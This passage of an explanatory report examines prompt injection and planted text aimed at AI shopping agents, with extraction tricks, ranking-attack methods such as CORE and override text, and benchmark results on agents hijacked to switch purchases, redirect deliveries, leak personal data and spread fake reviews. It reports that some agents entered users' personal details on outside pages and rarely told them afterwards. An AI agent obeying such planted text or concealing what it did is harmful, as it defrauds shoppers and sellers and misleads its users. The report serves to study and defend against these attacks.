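Other laws make it harder for a seller to return under a new name. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online marketplaces to collect a trader's contact details, identity document and payment account details before the trader can sell. In June 2025 the European Commission made a set of commitments by AliExpress legally binding, including some on tracing its traders. The US INFORM Consumers Act requires marketplaces to verify sellers only after they reach 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within 12 months. An honest seller in the kettle example would take four weeks to get there. Unless the marketplace chooses to check earlier, that gives a fraudster plenty of time to sell without being verified.

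None of these laws mentions text aimed at AI agents, but they cover some of it. A seller who poses as a customer and plants an instruction in a review has written a fake review, even if the instruction is meant for an AI agent, while a real customer who adds an instruction to an honest review probably hasn't. A seller who puts one in its own product description hasn't written a review, so regulators would have to rely on general bans on deceptive trading. The FTC has used its general powers against manipulated listings. In 2023 the supplement maker Bountiful agreed to pay $600,000 over claims that it had merged products on Amazon so that new ones displayed the ratings of established ones. Shoppers saw those ratings themselves, whereas a case about a hidden instruction would have to show that a shopper was misled through the agent.

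### The platforms' rules and interests

Google's spam policy now lists attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search as spam, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google published the wording in May 2026 as a clarification of existing rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The policy applies only to Google Search, so it doesn't cover what Alexa reads in an Amazon review or what a shopper's agent reads when it visits a shop directly. Amazon's bans on code, advertising and deceptive descriptions in listings indirectly cover some planted text.

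A marketplace has mixed incentives to enforce such rules. Digital Commerce 360 reported that Amazon took in $46.5 billion from services to outside sellers and $19.6 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. If a planted review moves a shopper from one $45 kettle to another on the same site, the marketplace's commission hardly changes. The marketplace is harmed later, if customers return the kettle or stop trusting the assistant. The potential loss of ad sales is a more immediate reason to act, because a seller who can get recommended for free has less need to buy an ad.

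Advertising revenue gives a marketplace a reason to keep outside agents away. Allouah and colleagues found that the shopping agents they tested were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored. If that holds for newer agents, ads lose value when outside agents do the shopping. A marketplace's own assistant is less of a threat to ad revenue, since the marketplace decides how it treats ads. But an assistant that favoured advertisers without disclosing it could mislead shoppers much as a planted review does, without any outside attacker.

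Even an honest assistant may not serve shoppers best. In the model by Guo and colleagues, the platform earns commission only on products it hosts, but the AI can also recommend products sold elsewhere. The platform chooses its product range and type of AI based on its own profits. In some cases, shoppers as a group end up worse off than under the range the platform would have chosen without AI.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

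Sellers can legitimately write for AI agents, and many do. A merchant who fills in every product attribute, states a kettle's noise level in decibels and answers common questions helps both the agent and the shopper. Yin and colleagues call such rewriting "white-hat", in contrast to "black-hat" prompt injection.

Rewriting product descriptions can also pay well. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system do this using data on competitors' sales. One round of edits raised the products' market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent, though the gain was statistically significant in only a quarter of the experiments. If eight products each had a 12.5% share, a gain of that size would raise one product's sales by 20% to 48%. The advantage would presumably shrink once competitors did the same.

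At the other extreme, an instruction that tells the agent to ignore other products is manipulation, and so is an invented noise rating. Concealment often indicates manipulation, but it isn't a reliable test. Google prohibits text hidden to influence its search systems, as well as "cloaking", which means showing search engines and human visitors different content in order to mislead. But it allows text that only screen readers can detect if it helps the people who use them.

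Persuasive wording is harder to judge. Nestaas and colleagues found that text swayed models more easily when it closely matched the user's request. If shoppers often ask for "the best quiet kettle", a seller can put those words in the title. Search engines have long encouraged sellers to use their customers' words, and the claim may be true. A marketplace would have to decide whether it is true before calling the title manipulative, and marketplaces have not checked this for the kettles they already list as "best".

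## How does planted text get from a listing into a recommendation?

Suppose the seller of a mediocre kettle edits its listing so that AI agents will recommend the kettle. The edit can affect a recommendation only if it survives text extraction and then each stage of the retrieval pipeline: the retriever, the reranker and the generator.

### Text that people can't see

A web page's display rules can hide a paragraph from readers or make it white on a white background. Many text extractors, the programs that turn a page into plain text for a model, ignore these rules, so the model receives the hidden text with nothing to distinguish it from the rest.

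Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council web page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Saxton concealed five of them, in a comment in the page's code, a block hidden by a display rule, white text on a white background, an image's text description, and a one-pixel element. The sixth was in a visible note. The extractor dropped the comment and the image description, which it didn't treat as page text. The other three concealed instructions and the visible note reached the model as ordinary page text.

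One of the four instructions that reached the assistant told it to describe a £52 subscription as free. Saxton asked his own AI system about the bins in three ways, including through an agent that could write files and send email. Each time, the system gave the right price, reported the instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. So hidden text can reach a model and still have no effect. But most of these instructions were blatant, such as one to email configuration files to an outside address, whereas a kettle seller would ask for something much more ordinary.

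The extractor determines which hidden text gets through. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, saved web pages with a tool that Anthropic provides for its Claude models. The tool's output began with the page's metadata, which browsers don't display on the page. It also kept the text descriptions of images, which Saxton's extractor had left out.

Extraction can also remove signs that the text was hidden. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected planted instructions from real web pages and tested 100 of them on 13 models by asking each to summarise the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, but in 1.1% when they received the full HTML, which still contained the code that hid the instruction.

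Part of that difference is misleading, because the HTML was often too long for the model and about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error. But a structured outline of the displayed page also cut the rate to 1.1%, with few errors. Such an outline keeps some information about what a person would see and may leave out some hidden text. Small models followed the planted text most often, in 8% of plain-text runs.

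Merchants have the same problem with the manuals and specification sheets that suppliers send them. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026), two common extractors passed hidden text in a Word document to the model as ordinary content. Some extractors also omit visible text because they read only the main body and skip headers, footers and footnotes, which often hold limits and disclaimers. In one example, the model's summary of a manual left out a pressure limit that appeared outside the main body. A supplier could therefore put a warning where a human reviewer would see it but an agent relying on such an extractor would not.

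Sellers have less room to hide text on a marketplace that bans code in listings, as Amazon does. But the ranking attacks described below work as part of the visible description.

### Three ways to write the text

The simplest attack is fixed override text, a few sentences that an attacker can add unchanged to any listing. The text instructs the model to put the product first, or redefines "relevant" so that the product qualifies. The attacker needs no access to the model.

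A more laborious attack uses a second language model to write the text. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, call their version CORE. It works in a loop:

1. A model drafts some text that favours the product.
2. The attacker adds the draft to the listing and asks the target model to rank the products.
3. A model compares the result with the ranking the attacker wants and revises the draft.
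4. The loop repeats until the two rankings are close enough or the attacker runs out of attempts.

CORE writes in one of two styles. The "reasoning" style works through a shopper's decision and arrives at the product, and the "review" style imitates a buyer who compared several products and preferred this one. The attacker must be able to query the model and see its rankings, but doesn't need to know its internals.

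The third kind of attack uses gradient search, which normally requires a copy of a model's internal weights. The attacker starts with a meaningless string, such as 20 exclamation marks, and tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^* \mid q, D),$$

where $q$ is the shopper's request, $D$ is the set of listings including the edited one, and $y^*$ is an answer that puts the attacker's product first. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as that answer becomes more likely. The gradient shows which changes to the string would reduce the loss, and the attacker repeats the calculation hundreds or thousands of times.

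Text produced by gradient search is often gibberish. Jin and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts text poorly. Their gradient strings scored between 1,000 and 2,000, compared with about 30 for ordinary listings, so a filter could spot them easily. Some later methods also penalise unnatural wording during the search.

The first papers on this kind of attack date from 2024. Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju showed that unreadable strings could reliably raise a product's rank. Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues had a language model write more natural text, using a "tree of attacks" that tries several revisions at once and develops the promising ones. Nestaas and colleagues wrote their instructions by hand.

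By 2026, reported success rates were very high. Jin and colleagues took ten products from an Amazon search, edited the last one and gave all ten to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 or Grok-3. The best version of the attack moved the last product into the top three in 86.6% of cases and to first place in 80.3%. Without an edit, it never reached the top five. But the edited listing went straight to the model, so it didn't have to compete for a place among the ten.

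### The whole pipeline

Yin and colleagues built a pipeline to test this. They used Amazon's ESCI dataset, which contains real product searches and labels each product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. For "quiet kettle", a descaler might be a complement. They ran 200 searches with each of two retrievers, BM25 and a dense retriever. BM25 is a standard formula that scores listings by the words they share with the search. The dense retriever converts the search and each listing into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for listings whose numbers are close to those of the search.

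The retriever passed ten products to the reranker, which passed its top five to the generator, which recommended three. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, served as both reranker and generator. The researchers attacked products that the reranker had originally placed sixth or tenth, too low to reach the generator.

They tried seven attacks: one fixed override text, both styles of CORE, the tree of attacks, and three gradient methods. In one set of runs, they skipped retrieval and guaranteed the edited listing a place among the ten. In the other, they put the edited listing back in the catalogue and ran the entire search again. For products that started tenth, these were the average success rates across the two retrievers:

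| Attack | Guaranteed a place among the ten | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed override text | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE, reasoning style | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| CORE, review style | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| Tree of attacks | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Three gradient methods | 1.3–2.3% | 0.8–2.0% |

Override text lost about two-thirds of its success once it had to get through retrieval, while CORE's reasoning style became more successful. An attacker who tested only the last stage could easily choose the wrong method.

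The gradient attacks had the lowest rates, but the pipeline isn't the main reason. In a side test, Yin and colleagues gave all ten products directly to the generator, with the edited one last, and gradient strings still succeeded only about 1% to 2% of the time. When Jin and colleagues gave gradient strings to larger models, also with the edited product last, home and kitchen products reached the top three in 42% to 47% of cases. The models and prompts differed, but it isn't clear which difference matters, so it's too early to conclude that gradient attacks don't work on product recommendations.

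The side test also shows that skipping the early stages can make an attack look weaker. CORE's reasoning style succeeded about 30% of the time when its listing was placed last and sent straight to the generator, well below its rate in the whole pipeline. Much of the gain comes from the reranker, a second language model that a marketplace may add to improve its rankings but that planted text can also influence. Across all seven attacks, adding a reranker raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, while passing on only the reranker's top five listings reduced it by 4.6 points.

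### Multiplying the rates

To see where an attack fails, it helps to split its success rate into three parts:

$$P(\text{recommended}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{top five} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{top five}).$$

With BM25, the retriever selected 50.5% of the listings with override text. The generator received 30.7% of those selected (15.5% of the original listings) and recommended 77.4% of those it received (12.0% of the original listings). The overall rate is the product of the three stage rates, $0.505 \times 0.307 \times 0.774 = 0.120$.

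The same calculation for override text and the strongest attack, CORE's reasoning style, gives:

| Attack and retriever | Retriever selects the listing | Reranker then puts it in the top five | Generator then recommends it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override text, BM25 | 50.5% | 30.7% | 77.4% | 12.0% |
| Override text, dense | 68.0% | 37.5% | 68.6% | 17.5% |
| CORE reasoning, BM25 | 91.0% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 48.0% |
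| CORE reasoning, dense | 98.5% | 73.6% | 81.4% | 59.0% |

Most of the stronger attack's advantage comes from getting its listing into the final five products that reach the generator. The two attacks differ much less at the generator. It recommended three of the five products, so a random choice would have given each a 60% chance.

Even with better retrieval, the override text would have failed in most cases. If BM25 had selected it as often as the dense retriever selected CORE's text, and the later rates had stayed the same, it would have succeeded in $0.985 \times 0.307 \times 0.774$, or about 23%, of cases.

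The reranker's low rate for override text is surprising because the same text reached the top five in 65% of the BM25 runs that guaranteed it a place. Position may explain part of the difference, since those runs always put the edited listing last in the reranker's input, where the reranker was most responsive to planted text. Moving a listing with override text from sixth to tenth in that input raised its chance of reaching the reranker's top three by about 35 percentage points. The generator, by contrast, was more responsive to planted text near the start. In a real search, a listing's position depends on the competing listings, so a seller can't count on either effect.

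### Why the shopper's own words help

BM25 makes it possible to see exactly how planted text can spoil its own chances. For each word in the search, a listing scores

$$\text{IDF} \times \frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\bar{d}}\right)},$$

where $f$ is the number of times the word appears in the listing, $|d|$ is the listing's length and $\bar{d}$ is the average length. IDF gives more weight to words that few listings contain, and $k_1$ and $b$ are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. The listing's total score is the sum over all the words in the search.

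Take the word "quiet" in a kettle listing of average length, and leave out the IDF, which an edit to one listing barely changes:

| Listing | Times "quiet" appears | Length compared with average | Score for "quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1× | 1.00 |
| With override text that never mentions quiet kettles | 1 | 2× | 0.71 |
| With text that repeats the search three times | 4 | 2× | 1.44 |

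The override text lowers the listing's score because it adds length without adding relevance. Repeating the search terms in the listing raises the score despite the extra length, but by less each time. Text unrelated to kettles can also make the listing a poorer match in a dense retriever, which doesn't count words.

CORE's reasoning style benefits from this by accident, because Yin and colleagues found that the example in its template leads the writing model to repeat the shopper's search several times. On the 55 searches run with both retrievers, the dense retriever placed these listings about 2.2 positions higher than BM25 did. In effect, the attack combines a new way of manipulating the language model with keyword stuffing, an old search spam technique.

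CORE also had an advantage over a real seller because it wrote its text for the exact search in the test and refined it on the same model that did the reranking and generating. A seller can guess that people will search for "quiet kettle", but not that someone will ask for a kettle that won't wake a baby through a thin wall. Text that repeats one popular search would probably do less well on other searches.

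The strongest attacks worked even when the product didn't suit the shopper's request. The researchers split the targets in tenth place equally among exact matches, substitutes, complements and irrelevant products. Judging by changes in ranking quality, both styles of CORE were similarly effective on all four groups, while the tree of attacks did worse on irrelevant products. A shopper who asks for a kettle could therefore be recommended an unrelated product, although the mismatch would be easy to notice.

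### Bigger models and a real shop

The 53.5% success rate may not carry over to a real shop, because the pipeline gave the models only titles and bullet points. A marketplace can also use ratings, reviews, brand reputation and sales history, which are harder for an attacker to forge, as Yin and colleagues note. Many assistants also rewrite the shopper's request or personalise the results.

Every attacked product in the test was also already close to the final five, and a difference of even a few places affected the success rate. When the product started sixth instead of tenth, override text succeeded in 28% to 30% of cases and CORE's reasoning style in 63.5% to 75.5%, depending on the retriever. A kettle in 400th place would have to pass hundreds of others to reach the final five, and the test didn't measure how often planted text can move a product that far.

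A larger model might not be any safer than Qwen3-8B. Before the pipeline test in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of four web passages to rank and added override text to one that hadn't come first. Text that redefined relevance moved its passage to the top in 38% of cases with Qwen3-8B, 97% with the larger Qwen3-32B, and 99.8% with GPT-4.1-mini. Larger models weren't always more vulnerable, though, and the test used web passages rather than products.

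Still, override text could succeed more than 14.8% of the time in a system with a bigger reranker. If the reranker had put every listing it received into the top five, override text would have succeeded in about 47% of cases with the dense retriever ($0.68 \times 1 \times 0.686$). Most of the remaining protection would come from the retriever.

Short passages were generally easier to exploit than long ones, possibly because the planted text made up a larger share of what the model read. That is a concern for shopping, where many listings are short.

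In a harsher test, Yin and colleagues added override text to every irrelevant passage among the 100 that the model reranked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of Qwen3-32B's ranking fell from 0.72 to between 0.16 and 0.40, depending on the text's wording and position. BM25 keyword search alone scored 0.51, so a marketplace would get better results by switching the reranker off if that many sellers attacked at once.

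Khodayari and Acharya found almost the reverse when they asked models to summarise web pages. Small models followed planted instructions in 4.2% of runs, large open models in 1.2% and closed commercial models in 0.6%. The type of instruction may explain the contradiction. Most of their planted instructions were to abandon the task, for example by outputting random numbers. Override text in a ranking test is meant to change the standard the model uses to do its assigned task. A more capable model may be better both at recognising the first kind as an attack and at carrying out the second.

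Caville and colleagues tested newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on requests for ranked recommendations, with a focus on tourism. Their attacker could edit one web page that already mentioned the business it wanted to promote. A second model revised the edit up to 20 times, using feedback on where the business ranked. The researchers tried 23 techniques, and the business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials.

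The loop stopped at the first success, so some edits may have succeeded partly by luck. When Caville and colleagues retested the successful edits in new sessions, the edits worked about 80% of the time on average. Half the trials had produced a successful edit, so a trial had roughly a 40% chance of producing one that would work on a given later attempt. The models always received the same pages in the same order, so these figures, like those of Jin and colleagues, do not measure the effect of retrieval.

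Plain statements that the business ranked first, and ready-made lists with it at the top, generally worked better than commands, though how much better depended on the model. They also look more like ordinary web content, so they are harder to screen out. CORE's text is hard to filter too, and the three off-the-shelf detectors that Yin and colleagues tried missed nearly all of it.

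## What happens when the agent can buy and post?

A bad recommendation does little harm until the shopper acts on it, and the shopper can check the product first. An agent with a saved card, a delivery address and a logged-in account can act before anyone checks. An attacker may then use a planted review to promote a product, but also to try to make the agent cancel an order, redirect a parcel or publish the shopper's address.

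Some of these actions are easier to undo than others. A shopper can usually return a kettle, but can't take back an address that strangers have read.

Letting the agent post also gives an attacker a way to collect stolen data. An attacker who can only write reviews has no access to the shopper's account. But if the agent posts a review containing the shopper's address, the attacker can read it on the public product page.

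### A working test shop

StakeBench tested these harms in OneStopMarket, a shop from WebArena, a public set of test websites. An agent can search the shop, read reviews, check out and manage orders, but the accounts and payments are fake. Wang and colleagues wrote 22 attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories, making 264 cases. They ran every case three times on each of two agent systems with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 3,168 attacked runs.

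For comparison, 1,296 of those runs put the attack in the user's own request. The results below come from the other 1,872, which used planted shop content. The attacker could also write ratings and seller details, but every planted instruction was in a review.

| Agent system and model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% |
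| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 45.3% |

NanoBrowser splits planning and navigation between separate modules, while BrowserUse runs everything in one loop. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse. A model's result in one agent is therefore a poor guide to its safety in another. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of agents and attacks and similarly found that the model, the software around it and the combination of the two all had significant effects on security.

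The averages also combine very different attacks. Grouping the templates by what the attacker wanted shows much larger differences. Each range below covers both agent systems and, where there were two templates, both of them:

| What the attacker wanted the agent to do | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Give a slanted assessment of a product | 100% | 75–94% |
| Buy the attacker's product instead | 83–100% | 53–75% |
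| Cancel the purchase | 56–97% | 64–86% |
| Change the delivery address or a similar detail | 0–89% | 83–86% |
| Post a damaging review | 6–39% | 58–61% |
| Place several orders instead of one | 0–67% | 14–75% |
| Publish order details or personal data | 0–3% | 11–53% |

GPT-5 almost never published private data, but it usually bought the attacker's product. An attack's pretext could matter as much as its goal. Two templates tried to redirect the delivery, and with GPT-5 in BrowserUse, one worked in 3% of runs and the other in 89%. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, but the gap is too large to be chance.

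Purchases had high attack success rates, but one of the two purchase templates was among those that let the agent buy a substitute if the reviews recommended one. When the agent read such a review and bought the substitute, Wang and colleagues counted the attack as successful, reasonably, because the attacker made the sale. The agent was wrong to trust one reviewer, but it hadn't disobeyed the shopper. One of the cancellation templates likewise let the agent decide from the reviews whether to buy or cancel. The overall rates of 42% to 69% therefore partly measure how readily the agents trusted reviews, and they overstate how often a stranger's review could make an agent defy its user.

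The wording of the shopper's request also affected how often the attack succeeded. In one purchase template, it succeeded in 78% of runs with the full request. The success rate fell to 66% when the request omitted permission to complete purchases with the saved account details, and to 61% when it omitted reasons such as being short of time.

GPT-5 also judged whether each attack had succeeded, even though it was one of the models being tested. Human reviewers checked half of the runs and agreed with 91% of its verdicts, so errors in judging are unlikely to explain the main results.

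### Four outcomes

StakeBench's separate measures of attack success and task disruption combine to give four outcomes, shown here with examples from the kettle search:

| | Task completed | Task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds** | "Stealthy parasitism": the agent buys the attacker's kettle, which is quiet and under $50 | "Compounded failure": the agent orders three kettles because a review claimed that single orders get lost |
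| **Attack fails** | "Robust behavior": the agent ignores the review and buys a suitable kettle | "Misaligned disruption": the agent doesn't do what the review asked, but gives up without buying anything |

Attacks aimed at users succeeded in about half of runs on both agent systems but disrupted the task in only about 19%. Even if every disrupted run was also a successful attack, the attacker succeeded and the agent still completed the shopper's task in at least about 31% of runs. A shop or AI company that looked for attacks by counting failed orders would miss all of these.

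Some of the runs counted as completed had still been compromised. With Gemini in NanoBrowser, one template got the agent to change the delivery details in 83% of runs, and the judge marked none of that template's runs as disrupted. The shopper would see a normal order confirmation and discover the problem a few days later, when the kettle didn't arrive. That delay may give the thief enough time.

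Attacks aimed at sellers succeeded most often, in 60% of runs on NanoBrowser and 57% on BrowserUse, partly because of how Wang and colleagues sorted the templates. The seller group includes slanted assessments and cancellations, which agents fell for easily, while the user group includes the theft of private data, which GPT-5 nearly always resisted. A switched purchase counts as harm to the user, although the seller of the better kettle loses the sale. An attack's success seems to depend more on what the attacker asks for than on who the victim is.

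Attacks on sellers also disrupted the user's task about twice as often, in 35% to 39% of runs. Most of the disruption came from templates that tried to make the agent post a bad review or place repeated orders, which a shopper is more likely to notice than a change of brand.

Another template was designed only to waste the agent's time. It put the same review on a chain of products, and each copy directed the agent to the next product as a safer choice. Between 44% and 61% of runs ended in a loop, and the attack disrupted the shopper's task in 67% to 78% of runs. An attacker could use this to make a marketplace useless to agents without stealing anything, although a cap on the number of steps would limit the time wasted.

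StakeBench assumes that the user can't step in once the agent has started, but some commercial agents, such as Dots, ask for approval before sensitive actions. A shopper who reads the confirmation screen might notice a strange delivery address, but the screen wouldn't show that the agent had passed over a better kettle.

### Planted text that fits the task

Attacks worked best when the planted instruction was close to what the shopper wanted. Wang and colleagues tested three variations of one purchase template. When the attacker's product was in the same category as the requested one, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser. When it was in a different category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. When the planted instruction was for something other than a purchase, the rates were 6% on BrowserUse and still 28% on NanoBrowser.

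Failed attacks of this last kind could still do damage. NanoBrowser's task was disrupted in 49% of those runs, compared with 8% when the products were similar. A marketplace might therefore notice clumsy attacks through failed orders but miss skilful ones, because its order figures would look normal.

Other tests show the same sensitivity to context. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), GPT-5 scrolled past a planted review without mentioning it while looking for discount codes on a test food-delivery site. On another task, it followed planted text that used role-play. Claude Sonnet 3.7 obeyed a planted message posing as an administrator's policy, but when another message offered a shortcut, it warned the user that the reviews looked like spam. One refusal is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to the next attempt.

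A platform could cheaply check for the mismatched ratings that made GPT-5 more cautious, but this would catch only careless attackers.

The attack in Wang and colleagues' Diet Pepsi test needed no instruction, only an altered picture of the 15-pack. The picture cut the agent's choices of the 12-pack from 21 in 30 runs to 6. When the page also showed ratings, with a low one for the 15-pack, the agent chose the 12-pack 19 times. The test covered one brand and one agent, BrowserUse with GPT-5, so it shows that pictures can mislead an agent but not how often they would.

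### Are better agents more exposed?

A planted review can only affect an agent that reaches it, and agents often fail earlier, for example by getting lost in the search results. To measure this, Wang and colleagues started BrowserUse at four points in the same purchase task. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that began at the shop's home page and 97.2% of runs that began at the planted text.

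The result is easier to interpret as a product:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(\text{agent reaches the text}) \times P(\text{agent follows it} \mid \text{reaches it}).$$

If the agent was equally susceptible in both tests, it reached the text in about 73% of the full runs, since $0.708 / 0.972 \approx 0.73$. Wang and colleagues conclude that their rates are probably a lower bound on the threat to a more capable agent, because it would get lost less often.

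That conclusion holds only if the second factor, how often agents follow the review once they reach it, stays the same. An agent that always reached the review but followed it half the time would have an attack success rate of 50%, well below 70.8%. Progress that makes agents better at navigating a shop may also make them better at spotting a trick, and developers train new models specifically to resist planted instructions.

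*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection across many kinds of agent, has mixed evidence on whether weak models are compromised less often because they are less capable. Attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%, which fits that explanation. But they compromised the newer GPT-5.4 in only 12.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same 8.4% rate as GPT-5-Nano but completed more tasks when not under attack (75% against 65%), so a low compromise rate doesn't have to come from incompetence. However, Haiku's completion rate fell to 53% during attacks.

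A better test would distinguish, for every agent, between resisting an attack and being unable to carry it out. Wu and colleagues did this by pairing each attack with a harmless task that required the same steps. They credited an agent with a defence only if it could complete the harmless version. Attacks succeeded in 33% of runs on open-source agents and less often on commercial ones. Those figures also include malicious requests from users and deceptive page designs, so they can't be compared directly with StakeBench's. But the lower rates for commercial agents don't easily fit a simple rule that better products are more exposed.

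Both models tested in StakeBench date from 2025. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included newer models and used planted instructions collected mostly from real websites. Replayed unchanged, these instructions worked on only a few percent of tasks. When an AI system rewrote them using feedback from each failure, their success rate averaged 79% across the agents attacked and reached 95%.

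Together, these results suggest that a careless attacker is much less likely to succeed against a current agent than StakeBench implies, but a persistent one still has a good chance. It remains plausible that capability itself increases exposure when agents differ only in how well they navigate, but real upgrades change much more than navigation.

### Attacks that lead the agent elsewhere

An attacker can also plant a review meant to make the agent use parts of the site unrelated to the shopper's task. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cross-site prompting", after cross-site scripting, an older attack that plants malicious code on an honest website so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. In cross-site prompting, the attacker plants ordinary language and relies on the site's own features to do the damage. The paper's example is a review that gets an agent to reply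 with its user's credit card details.

In tests on WebArena's sites, an agent using GPT-5.4-mini clicked on three kinds of fake pop-up in 64%, 93% and 100% of runs. But a click counted as a success whether or not any theft followed, and a reviewer can't normally create a pop-up, though an advertiser may be able to. A separate test used planted text to try to make the same agent change the email address on the user's account, which could let an attacker take over the account. The attack succeeded in one of 21 attempts under one setting and in none of 21 under another. The low rate fits the pattern in StakeBench, where attacks that strayed from the shopping task were the least successful.

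Villa and colleagues exclude fake reviews that only influence a choice from their definition of the problem, because an agent asked to buy the best-reviewed product needs to read reviews. Restricting what the agent can do won't help if the attacker wants it to complete its task but choose a bad product.

An earlier, separate study, *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), showed that a review could send an agent to another website. The researchers set up a local copy of WebArena's shop, which runs on Magento, software that many real shops use. The user asked for a screen protector and a list of the reviewers who praised its resistance to fingerprints. The researchers used an ordinary customer account to post a review containing an instruction, and the agent followed it to web addresses they had chosen, including malware downloads and phishing pages, which imitate genuine sites to collect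 personal details. They also got the agent to send out private information as part of a web address.

An automated search had produced the planted text. It had a small language model rewrite known attacks and kept the versions that worked on the most tasks. It needed feedback only on whether each attempt had succeeded, which a real attacker could often learn by checking who had visited their own site. In a related benchmark, the search raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 36% to 60%. Wang, Siu and colleagues reported no success rate for the shop, so their result shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. All three research groups used WebArena's test sites, and none attacked a live marketplace with its own moderation.

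In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Kankaala describes a similar experiment that the security company F-Secure ran in a shop of its own. A planted review offered a discount code on an outside page. The agent visited the page in 12 of 100 runs and entered the user's name, date of birth and Social Security number, and it almost never told the user afterwards. F-Secure sells protection against online scams, and Kankaala deliberately used a cheap Claude Haiku model with vague instructions and a memory full of personal data. Even so, the agent didn't obey textbook commands to ignore its instructions, but the discount offer worked because the user had asked for the best deal.

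Palo Alto Networks, another security company, has described two frauds that might target retailers. In the first, a page of deals contains hidden text that makes a shopper's agent add a $100 gift card to the order, addressed to the thief. The shopper sees only a total and approves it. Signed payment mandates may not prevent this, because planted text can influence what the agent puts in the mandate before anyone signs it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found this with product descriptions. In the second fraud, text in a listing leads the agent to request a refund without proof that the customer has returned the item.

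The company's researchers created these scenarios with help from language models and did not observe them in use. The refund fraud would also require the merchant to issue a refund without doing its own check for the returned parcel.

### From one agent to the next

An agent that can post can also be used to plant content for other agents to read. In *Mind the Web* (2025), researchers got Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, to publish a comment that its user hadn't requested. StakeBench comes closer to showing how planted content could spread from one agent to another. In one template, an existing review falsely claims that a product is contaminated and urges AI assistants to repeat the warning. The agent then posts a new review repeating the claim, and any agent that visits the page later finds two apparently independent warnings.

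A hijacked agent's copy of the review may be more convincing than the original, because the agent posts from the account of a real customer, who has probably met any spending requirement for posting reviews, like Amazon's. The marketplace could trace the copy to that customer, who may know nothing about it.

Whether such a review would spread depends on how many agents read it before the marketplace removes it, and on how many of them post a copy. Suppose that 20 agents with permission to post read each copy:

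| Share of agents that post a copy | New copies per review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | Dies out |
| 6% | 1.2 | Grows slowly |
| 60% | 12 | Grows very quickly |

Rates in StakeBench ranged from 6% to 61%, but real rates should be far lower because the users in that test had asked their agents to write a review based on recent comments, which few shoppers do. To keep the chain going, a copy also has to reproduce the instruction. If it contains only the false claim, later agents may believe the claim without repeating it. Wang and colleagues didn't test a second generation.

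*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers demonstrated instructions that copy themselves, including between email assistants. Planted text can also spread without a public post. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) notes that when one agent summarises a malicious page or hands part of its task to another agent, the second agent can be affected without opening the page.

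An agent can even save planted text and act on it later. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes a test in which a model from the Qwen family read a product page for a computer monitor. The page ended with a forged answer from the shop, stating that its payment details had changed. The agent completed its user's task but also saved the new details in its long-term memory for later orders. Removing the forged answer from the page would protect other shoppers' agents, but this one would keep paying the attacker until someone found the saved details.

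## Can misleading data steer an agent without instructions?

Suppose the seller of the $45 kettle falsely claims in its listing that the kettle used to cost $90, that it is a best seller and that only two are left, but includes no instructions to the agent. A filter that looks for commands would find none. The agent wouldn't be disobeying anyone by recommending the kettle, since the shopper asked for a good one under $50 and the listing makes this one look like a bargain.

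To resist misleading data, an agent has to judge whether a claim is true, or at least how much weight an unverified claim deserves. Several research groups have measured how much weight agents currently give such claims.

### What a sales claim is worth

The usual way to measure a claim's influence on an agent is to count how often the agent picks the product that carries it. This method can't separate two strong claims if the agent picks the product nearly every time with either one. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) instead raised the price of the product with the claim until the agent stopped picking it.

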